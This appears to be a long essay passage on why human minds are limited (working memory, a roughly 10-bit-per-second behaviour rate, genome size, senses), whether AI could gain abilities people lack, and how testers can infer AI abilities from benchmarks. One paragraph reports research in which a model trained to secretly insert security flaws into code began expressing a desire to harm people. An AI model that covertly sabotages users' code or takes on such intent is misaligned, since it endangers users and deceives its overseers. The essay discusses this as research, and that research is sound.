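Nobody knows why the number is so small. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggested that the brain may have to match the items against each other. If it compares every pair, the work grows roughly as n² for n items, so going from five items to nine raises it from 25 to 81. If it tries the items in every possible order, the work grows as n! and rises from 120 to 362,880. A few more items could then take thousands of times as much work. No measurements support this guess, but it shows how a larger working memory might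 not be worth having even if selection could produce one. Working memory might also still be evolving to be larger, since the human lineage's brains roughly tripled in size within the past three million years.

Pen and paper let people keep track of more than they can hold in mind, as another commenter noted, but people still have to compare the written items themselves. A reader with fifty facts on a page can think about only a few at a time, and might miss a pattern that depends on all fifty.

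If another ape had a better working memory than ours, selection could presumably have given us one too. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a possible case in 2007. They had taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In each trial, five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the participant had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals were visible for only 0.21 seconds, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu still succeeded in about 80% of trials, while university students managed about 40%.

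But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people they trained on the same task became as accurate as Ayumu. The task also requires less memory than it seems to, because the squares still mark where the numerals were, and the player has to remember only which of 120 possible orders is correct. Ayumu may have learned the skill more easily than people do, but the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees have a kind of memory that people lack.

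### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people turn what they perceive or know into deliberate behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, so their fingers are evidently not the main limit.

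Champion video-game players also reach only about 10 bits per second. Zheng told The New York Times (2024) that she had expected them to be faster because their fingers move so quickly. They have fewer keys to choose from than a typist, however. Perception without movement is similarly slow. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second.

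Psychologists had found signs of a fixed rate long before. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which William Hick varied the number of options people had to choose between. Each doubling of the options, which adds one bit, lengthened their reaction time by about the same amount. Zheng and Meister give a rate of 5 bits per second for such experiments, which means each doubling adds about a fifth of a second.

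The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it does not. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if we count its sounds but only about 13 if we count its words, according to figures in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Zheng and Meister's list ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. So 10 is a rough figure, but by any plausible count the rate for behaviour is far below the rate at which the senses take in information. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and six million of them can transmit 1.6 billion, over 100 million times the typist's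 output.

Some of that gap is unsurprising, because neighbouring cone cells mostly carry the same information and little of what a typist sees is relevant to the next keystroke. It is harder to explain why the brain needs billions of neurons for deliberate behaviour when a single cortical neuron, firing a few spikes per second at about two bits each, can carry roughly 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that he and Zheng call the ratio "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

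According to Scientific American, researchers suspect that the limit of 10 bits per second on human thought has something to do with the brain's need to switch tasks and combine information from different circuits. They have also suggested that our ancestors' surroundings changed slowly enough for that speed to suffice. If so, a faster mind, or one that could follow several trains of thought at once, was not worth having. It could equally be that evolution was unable to produce such a mind, and neither explanation has much direct evidence.

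People with photographic memories would be an exception to the limit, but Zheng and Meister think the evidence for them is weak. A 1970 report described a person who combined two random patterns of 10,000 dots seen on different days, which would have required taking in about 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports followed. Anyone with such a memory should also win the world memory championships, but the best scores there are still within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second.

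### Inherited and learned knowledge

The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Identifying the target of each synapse among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. The full wiring diagram would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

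Genes supply general rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron should connect, and experience settles many of the details. Spiders can build webs without being taught, but no animal inherits a large store of knowledge. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may even help, by favouring rules that work in many situations over ones that fit a few special cases.

Being born with an adult's knowledge is among the abilities on this list most clearly out of evolution's reach. The largest known genome, a fern's, has about 160 billion letters, which is still more than 10,000 times too small to hold that knowledge. A large enough genome would also be impossible to maintain, because at the human mutation rate each child would have tens of millions of new copying errors instead of about 70.

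What a person learns can't be copied directly into anyone else, because it is stored largely in the strengths of synapses, which have their effect only within one brain's particular wiring. People have to rely on speech, writing and demonstration instead. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts the upper limit on the brain's storage at about five bits for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses. Dictating all of that at 39 bits per second would take about 400,000 years. Bostrom cites a far lower estimate of what an adult actually remembers, about a billion bits, which would still take ten months of non-stop talking. Much of it, such as how to ride a bicycle, would be hard to put into words at all. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) describes the result as "a backlog of conclusions within our own minds", since people can work out much more than they can pass on.

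Copying skills directly between brains seems a good candidate for a trait behind a wide fitness valley. Animals would need ways to read their own synapses and change another animal's, plus a shared scheme for matching the two brains, and none of these seems useful without the others. Few biologists have studied the question, though. In 2018 Alexis Bédécarrats and colleagues reported that injecting RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones made a defensive reflex last longer, as training does. Other researchers were sceptical, and prolonging a reflex is much simpler than transferring a skill.

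### Senses that other animals have

Human eyes respond to wavelengths from about 380 to 700 nanometres, and human ears to frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz. Many animals can sense more than this. Bees see ultraviolet light, pit vipers detect infrared, and sharks sense the weak electric fields of their prey, so selection can build these abilities, at least from some starting points. Our early mammal ancestors were probably active mostly at night, and they lost two of the four types of colour-sensing cone that their own ancestors had. Some primates later regained a third type.

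Bats and toothed whales separately evolved echolocation, the ability to find objects by making sounds and listening to the echoes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, which he compares to calculators being better at arithmetic. But people can echolocate too. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues, and in 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues reported that both blind and sighted volunteers had learned the basics in ten weeks. By the definition used here, echolocation therefore has a human analogue, though bats are better at it. Most people can see where they are going, so echolocating as well as a bat probably wouldn't have been worthwhile for them.

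The magnetic sense is a better example. Animals such as migrating robins and sea turtles navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. Biologists still disagree about how this works, but one leading idea is that the field alters a chemical reaction in a light-sensitive protein in birds' eyes. In 2019 Connie Wang and colleagues found that rotating a weak magnetic field around people changed the brain waves of some of them, although none noticed anything. No one has shown convincingly that people can navigate this way. A magnetic compass may not have helped primates that lived in small areas and had good eyesight very much, or they may have lacked the parts it could have evolved from.

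No animal is known to form images from radio waves, and physics rules it out. The sharpness of an image depends on the width of the eye divided by the wavelength. An animal would need an eye about six kilometres wide to see as sharply with one-metre radio waves as an eye with a three-millimetre pupil does with green light.

### Talents that no mind has had

Bostrom argued that there could be "possible but non-realized cognitive talents", enormously useful mental abilities that no person has. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal, so ordinary musical ability must depend on special circuitry as well as general intelligence. Bostrom inferred that there may be other useful circuits that nobody has. This is plausible, but we can't work out how many useful circuits all humans lack from cases where a missing circuit removes an ability.

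*Superintelligence 5* lists expected advantages of digital minds, many of which are the reverse of a limit on the brain. The hardware advantages are faster components and communication, more components, better memory and greater reliability. In software, engineers could edit and copy digital minds, let them share memories, give them the same goals, and build in dedicated systems for subjects such as engineering. People find seeing easy and geometry hard, although seeing takes far more computation, because evolution gave them dedicated machinery for sight but not for geometry.

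Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, develops this last idea with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. We see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A mind with a similar sense for computer code might look at two programs that calculate the same numbers in different ways and see that they were the same, which a programmer has to work out. Sotala also suggests that digital minds could swap skills as self-contained modules, that they need not get bored, and that copies of one mind might cooperate without self-interest.

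Extra hardware would speed up some tasks more than others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that n processors make a task 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster, where f is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If f is 95%, a thousand processors make the task only about 20 times faster. Sotala acknowledges that many of the other advantages he describes assume that minds are easy to understand and modify. People can copy a program without understanding how it works, but they would need that understanding to design a new sense for it, unless training happened to produce one.

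Solé and Seoane used biology to ask which possible kinds of mind evolution had not produced. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 340 million years and have differently organised brains, yet their minds have much in common. Octopuses, which are more distantly related, solve many of the same problems. If separate lineages keep evolving similar minds, there may not be many kinds of mind to find. Solé and Seoane answered their own question of whether there are alien minds with "Yes and no", because artificial systems need not follow biological constraints but the range of possible designs may still be narrow. The animal evidence is limited, however, because all these animals use neurons and have to find food and avoid predators, which may explain their similarities. The 2022 paper also judged AI to be very far from real language ability, which now looks wrong.

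In a later paper, *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew three maps of known minds. The first covers living systems that mostly lack neurons, such as single cells and slime moulds. The second covers animals and artificial agents, and the third covers people paired with AI systems. Each map has three axes, such as computational complexity or the amount of interaction between individuals, and each has large empty regions.

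On the second map, a wide gap separates animals from machines along the axis for agency, which is how much a system's continued existence depends on its own choices. An animal that chooses badly may die, whereas a program that does so can be restarted by its owner. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to physical constraints and the accidents of evolution. But they say that the empty parts of the first map are possible and that evolution and engineers have not explored them yet. The third map gives some support to this view, since its region for complex AI in rich conversation with people was mostly empty until language models filled it.

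The maps are better for suggesting ideas than for testing them. Solé and colleagues placed the systems relative to one another by judgement, without measured scales, and different axes would produce different gaps. None of the axes corresponds to working memory or the speed of deliberate behaviour, so the maps can't show whether a mind without those limits is possible.

The explanations below are the most likely ones for each limit on present evidence. Evolution may not have had enough time to overcome a limit, but this is a serious possibility only for working memory and perhaps brain size, because brains with spikes and axons have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

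| Limit | Ability beyond it | Likely reason people lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | More neurons, with more of them active at once | Not worth the food (fairly sure) |
| Head size at birth | A larger or more developed brain at birth | Too costly for mother or child (causes disputed) |
| Signal speed | Millions of dependent steps per second | Out of reach for neurons (very sure) |
| Wiring volume | Direct links between all parts of a large mind | Out of reach, for chips as well (very sure) |
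| Working memory | Comparing dozens of facts at once | Unknown |
| About 10 bits per second of behaviour | Several streams of deliberate thought and action | Unknown, perhaps not worth having |
| Size of the genome | Detailed knowledge from birth | Out of reach (very sure) |
| No direct access to synapses | Copying a skill from one brain to another | Probably out of reach (little studied) |
| Range of the senses | Magnetic navigation, electric sense, ultraviolet vision | Not worth having, or no suitable starting point (varies by sense) |

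## How much does absence in nature tell us about AI?

If people lack an ability only because of some limit on brains, an AI system might have it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ability X would be useful.
2. Human brains lack X because of limit L.
3. AI development does not face limit L.
4. So AI systems may gain X.

The argument works best for copying skills. Copying Mandarin from a native speaker would be very useful, but people can't do it because nobody can read or set the synapses in a brain directly. Developers can read and set every weight in a neural network, and anyone who has a model's weights can start a second copy that knows everything the first learned in training. For most other abilities, at least one premise is less certain.

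### Testing the premises

An AI system gains an ability only if training rewards it or developers build it in. Robins benefit from a magnetic sense, but a model that learns only from text wouldn't, so training wouldn't produce one.

If people lack X only because it was useless to their ancestors, premise 2 is false, but AI systems may still gain X if training rewards it. For example, hunter-gatherers didn't need to find mistakes in a million lines of computer code, but training can reward that ability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. If so, new abilities are most likely to appear in tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as writing a program that has to pass a test.

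The absence of an ability from nature is evidence against finding it in AI only to the extent that the cause of the absence also applies to AI. For human limits, the cause is often a guess. Nobody knows, for instance, why deliberate behaviour runs at only about ten bits per second. If slow neurons cause the limit, faster components would remove it. But if the cause is that any mind has trouble pursuing several plans at once, AI systems might face the limit too.

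An AI system may share a limit with the brain even when its components don't. A chip can carry out millions of steps in a second, each depending on the one before. But most large language models with public designs pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, at most a little over a hundred, before choosing the next word. That is close to the number of neural steps a person can fit into a second. The models' limit is easier to get around than the brain's, because developers can change the design and a model can write down part of its work and continue from there.

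Training can't reach some abilities either, as the example of large parities showed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, cites two experiments from 2025 with contrasting results. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in the text they had first learned from. Donoway and colleagues found that small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Nobody has mapped which abilities training can't reach. But there is no reason to expect them to be the same ones evolution couldn't reach, so AI should be able to learn some abilities that brains lack.

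### A person or a civilisation?

People already have many of the abilities on the last section's list when they use tools. Sailors have navigated by magnetic compass for about nine hundred years. Radio telescopes form images from radio waves, and a company with a thousand employees can pursue a thousand tasks at once. "No human analogue" refers to what people can do unaided, so the term covers even a Geiger counter's ability to detect radiation, and an ability it covers need not be alarming. For oversight, it makes more sense to compare an AI system with the overseers as they work in practice, with their instruments, colleagues and time.

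This comparison removes only some abilities from the list. No tool lets one person copy a skill from another's brain or hold a hundred facts in mind at once, and people can only build tools that someone has thought of. People also have to take in a tool's results before they can use them. A navigator reads the compass, looks at the chart and thinks about both, whereas an AI system that took in magnetic readings directly could combine them with thousands of other measurements before giving an answer.

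Civilisation as a whole may also be unlikely to reach some ideas that it could easily understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Artiles and colleagues on an "alien space of science", made up of coherent research directions that existing groups of scientists would probably never propose. Once somebody proposes one, scientists can test it in the usual way.

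### Are there only a few ways to build a mind?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same designs, such as the camera-like eye that octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately. If there are few good designs for minds too, AI developers may end up with the same ones evolution did. Gould argued instead in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life ran again, accidents would change its course and nothing like us would appear.

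Experiments with bacteria partly support both men. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from a single strain, and all twelve adapted to the laboratory in broadly similar ways. But in 2008 Zachary Blount and colleagues reported that only one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,500 generations, even though every flask had always contained citrate. When they reran that population's evolution from frozen samples, none of the samples from the first 15,000 generations produced the ability again, so it seems to have depended on earlier mutations that happened by chance.

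In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between the two. Related species share much of their developmental machinery, so he counts their similarities as weaker evidence than similarities between distant lineages. He still thinks basic minds evolved independently in vertebrates, in arthropods, and in octopuses and their relatives, but he thinks human-like intelligence may have been a fluke.

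As before, we can't infer much from animals about what training on text and running on chips will produce. Even if Conway Morris is entirely right about design, the argument from limits would still hold for speed, memory and copying. Aeroplanes, for example, have wings as birds and bats do, but some can fly faster than sound, which no bird or bat can.

### Learning from human text

The best reason to expect AI systems to have familiar abilities is that language models learn to predict text written mostly by people. Predicting what a politician or a character in a story will say next requires some model of that person's beliefs and aims. Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that language models simulate in this way. According to the persona selection model, the second stage of training uses conversations between a user and an assistant, and it mostly selects and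 refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

If this hypothesis is right, training a model to give a certain response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then began expressing a desire to harm people. When the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, writing the same code no longer implied malice, and this broader change did not occur.

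Looking inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and also drives this kind of misbehaviour. In another study, fewer than 1% of the patterns researchers could identify were new after the second stage of training. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

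Some behaviour is harder to explain with a human-like persona. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose their own goals while learning a task. Their choices differed from those of human participants, and telling the models to act like human participants had little effect.

But even a very human-like character need not have human abilities. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to approach tasks with human-like intentions, but they accept that its abilities depend on the network. For example, language models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, which they attribute to the network simulating its character badly. If a chatbot with a human manner can lack abilities that most people have, it can presumably also have abilities that no person has.

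Learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists enormous numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The page's author could have multiplied primes to get each number, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and would have to factorise it to predict the primes. Training therefore rewards an ability the author didn't need, but it may never produce that ability, because a nearly correct method of factorising may not improve the model's predictions.

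AI does not always need human examples to learn. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues trained networks from random weights to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any person, without showing them any human games. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, objects that Go is too simple and self-contained for us to learn much from it about the real world. That is fair, but language models now get much of their training from trial and error too. Marks and colleagues did not find that their hypothesis predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training. They think it could weaken if developers start training models on information people have no feel for, such as genomic data or industrial sensor readings.

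### Do AI systems converge?

AI systems might also become alike because they all learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In its experiments, larger image and language models matched each other more closely in which things they represented as similar.

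One of their measures uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it finds the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, then does the same for the caption with a language model. The score is the average share of the two groups of ten that match, which would be about 1% by chance. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) got 13.5% for one pair of models. When they drew the neighbours from 15 million examples, the score fell to 0.8%, which is very low but still far above chance for a set that size. In a set that large, an image model might match a photograph of a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

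Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks tend to score higher on other measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the examples, even when there is no real similarity. Wider layers produce more agreement by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and calculated a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. They then corrected each score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if that is negative. For example, if s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20.

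After this correction, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one overall measure but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on the whole arrangement.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the correction can itself hide a trend, because it works on the best score across all layers. For one family of models, agreement rose with size before the correction (a trend of 0.68) and fell with size after it (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the direction of the trend did not change. They also attribute at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found to the choice of ten neighbours, since ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer together than ten out of 1,024. So there is good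 evidence that models agree on broad categories, but whether they are converging on anything more is still open.

But these studies compare models with each other, and models could converge on something unlike a human mind. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared image-recognition networks with primates. As the networks' accuracy on a standard test rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Above that, more accurate networks predicted it less well.

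Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, they eventually became less human-like, and the most accurate ones relied more on things like backgrounds and watermarks. Training a network to use the parts that people had marked made it more human-like again, so the difference comes from what developers reward and is not inevitable. Language models may behave differently from these image classifiers.

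### Ghosts and alien minds

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks developers are making ghosts rather than animals, by which he means imperfect replicas of humanity distilled from its documents. A newborn zebra can run within an hour because evolution has already largely set up its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they start by training a model on internet text, a step Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He thinks ghosts could later become more like animals or end up permanently different.

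Karpathy's *The space of minds* gives a reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven. Animals can die from failing at almost any task, so evolution favours all-round ability. A language model doesn't die if it can't count the letters in a word, and its developers may not even notice the failure as long as it does well on the tasks they reward.

Pachocki goes further and writes that the intelligence that comes from this kind of training "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". He argues that it can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He gives no measurements. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system scores 9 out of 10 at programming and 2 at judging character, while a person scores 5 and 7. Which is better overall depends on how much each ability counts, and someone who wants to break into a computer network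 may need only the programming. Individual abilities can still be compared, and Pachocki himself writes that AI is surpassing people on more and more of them.

Pachocki's claim and those of Marks and colleagues are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people call AI "alien" because of its abilities, its goals or its ideas. Pachocki's claim is about abilities, whereas the persona selection model is mainly about goals and character. An AI system could therefore have the manners and motives of a person and still have abilities that no person has.

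### Abilities to test for

The premises are uncertain, and removing one obstacle may leave others. We therefore can't use the argument to predict which abilities AI systems will gain, or when, but it can help us decide where to look for them.

| Ability to test for | Human limit that AI may avoid | What might still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a skill from one model to another | No direct access to synapses | Models with different training may have no matching parts |
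| Comparing hundreds of facts at once | Small working memory | Training may seldom reward it |
| Long chains of unwritten reasoning | Slow neurons | A fixed number of layers for each word |
| Following many lines of thought together | About ten bits per second of deliberate behaviour | Coordination may be hard for any mind |
| Finding patterns in raw genomic or sensor data | A fixed set of senses | Developers may not train on such data |

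People made this list mostly by imagining stronger versions of abilities that humans or other animals already have. We have been poor at guessing what other minds can do, even those of animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how psychologists long denied that animals had complex minds, then were surprised by what they found in crows, parrots, octopuses and even honey bees. An AI system could have an ability that nobody would think to list.

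Testers can sometimes detect such an ability anyway. In the 1790s, the naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles, while bats with blocked ears bumped into them. Most of his contemporaries dismissed the idea that bats found their way by hearing, because bats seemed to fly in silence. In 1938, Donald Griffin and George Pierce picked up the bats' calls with a detector for sounds too high for people to hear. Spallanzani did not know such sounds existed, but he had noticed the bats doing something they should not have been able to do. People who test AI systems can likewise investigate successes they can't explain.

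## Does failing an easier test show that an AI lacks a harder ability?

An employer can safely skip the calculus test for an applicant who can't add up a bill. People who test AI systems would like to skip harder tests in the same way, because these are often slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Whether they can depends on how reliably an AI that fails the easier test also fails the harder one.

### Why exams work for people

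In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all mental tests. Spearman proposed that performance on every test depends on a general ability, which he called g, and on abilities specific to that test.

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations in a table of scores. With a single factor, a person's score on test i is

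scoreᵢ = λᵢ·g + a part specific to that test,

where the scores and g are scaled to have a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g. The factor explains a share λᵢ² of the variance on that test, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If both loadings are 0.7, g explains about half of the variance on each test, and the correlation between them is about 0.5. That is a realistic figure, since according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) g typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

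A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions, so on its own it would make failing an easier test only moderate evidence of lacking a harder ability. But people also largely find the same tasks easy. For instance, calculus uses arithmetic, and schools teach arithmetic first. The inference from failure depends on both the correlations and this shared order of difficulty.

### Do AI abilities go together?

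AI models' abilities appear to correlate even more strongly than people's. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, that together explained 82% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a single general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests.

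Later studies used newer models and harder benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of general capability. In 2025, its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that one dimension captured about half of the variance in the benchmark scores. A second, barely significant dimension distinguished models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* put the general factor's share of the variance at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* put it at 90% for 19 models on five. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*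 (2026) reports signs of five factors rather than one in its raw scores.

The higher percentages partly reflect which models the researchers included. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a general part, which rises as AI improves and has variance V, and a specific part with variance 1. The correlation between two tests is then V/(V + 1). V might be 9 among models from the past six years, giving a correlation of 0.9, but only 1 among models released in the same month, giving 0.5. Similarly, vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children aged four to sixteen, but not much within a single school class. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), and it warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. An overseer assessing a new model already knows that it is better than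 one from 2019, so she needs to know how closely abilities correlate among models released around the same time.

Factor analysis also can't detect a new ability until some models in the sample have it and others don't. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require, points out that an ability explains none of the differences between models if they all have it or all lack it.

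It also matters why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. But a model that is bad at easy programming tasks would have to be bad at hacking in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world a developer who trained a model for hacking alone could produce one that fails most ordinary tests. Epoch AI treats the Claude dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It also warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own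 field.

Even if models' scores on two tasks are perfectly correlated, a model that fails the task people find easier may still pass the harder one. Suppose that every model scores exactly 40 points more on task A than on task B, but people find B easier. A tester who sees a model score 30 on B might conclude that it has no chance at A, where it would score 70. Testers could avoid this mistake by learning which tasks are easier for models, though they would have to check again whenever developers changed how they train models.

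### Jagged abilities

Researchers call this uneven pattern jaggedness, a term from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave an example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Models from the previous year answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, which Toner guessed her three-year-old would be able to do within a year.

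She gave several reasons to expect jaggedness to last. One, which Pachocki also described, is that training is uneven, since a computer can mark mathematics but not business strategy. Some jobs come with all the necessary information in writing, while others depend on knowing which colleague to phone. People constantly try to trick models in some fields and never do in others. Jobs also differ in whether they involve physical work. These differences have little to do with what people find hard. She argued that AI might keep getting better while remaining bad at some important things.

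Results from autumn 2026 fit that description. In November, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its staff did not judge any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer who knew only how well the models scored arguments would seriously underestimate their ability to program.

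Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure jaggedness by first subtracting the average human score on each task from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, the typical distance of a person's score from the average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition. The human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above their average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Its index for these two tasks is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages on the same tasks, which gives an index of 0.91.

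Two tasks are far too few to show that AI is becoming less jagged, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as a worked example. They expect jaggedness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. They also suggest capping scores in their index at three standard deviations above the human average, so that extreme results don't dominate it. A model that slightly outperforms the best person in a thousand would then score nearly the same as one that outperforms everybody by a factor of a million.

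### Measuring AI on human scales

Other measures are scaled to human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4% for working memory and nothing for storing new long-term memories.

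Because the test covers things most adults can do, it exposes weaknesses that a harder exam would miss. But a model with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would still score 90%, so the total can hide those weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this averaging, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. GPT-5 scored zero in at least one ability, so multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give it an overall score of zero.

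But the profile doesn't measure abilities that people lack. Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory by analysing how people's test scores differ, and an ability that nobody has can't make those scores differ. Factor analysis therefore couldn't have found one, just as factor analysis of AI models can't find an ability they all lack. The profile also doesn't measure extraordinary skill in a familiar subject, since a model that has earned its 10% for mathematics gets nothing more for proving new theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure human-level AI, so leaving these abilities out was not a mistake. But a score of 57% doesn't mean that the system is 57% as capable, or 57% as dangerous, as a person.

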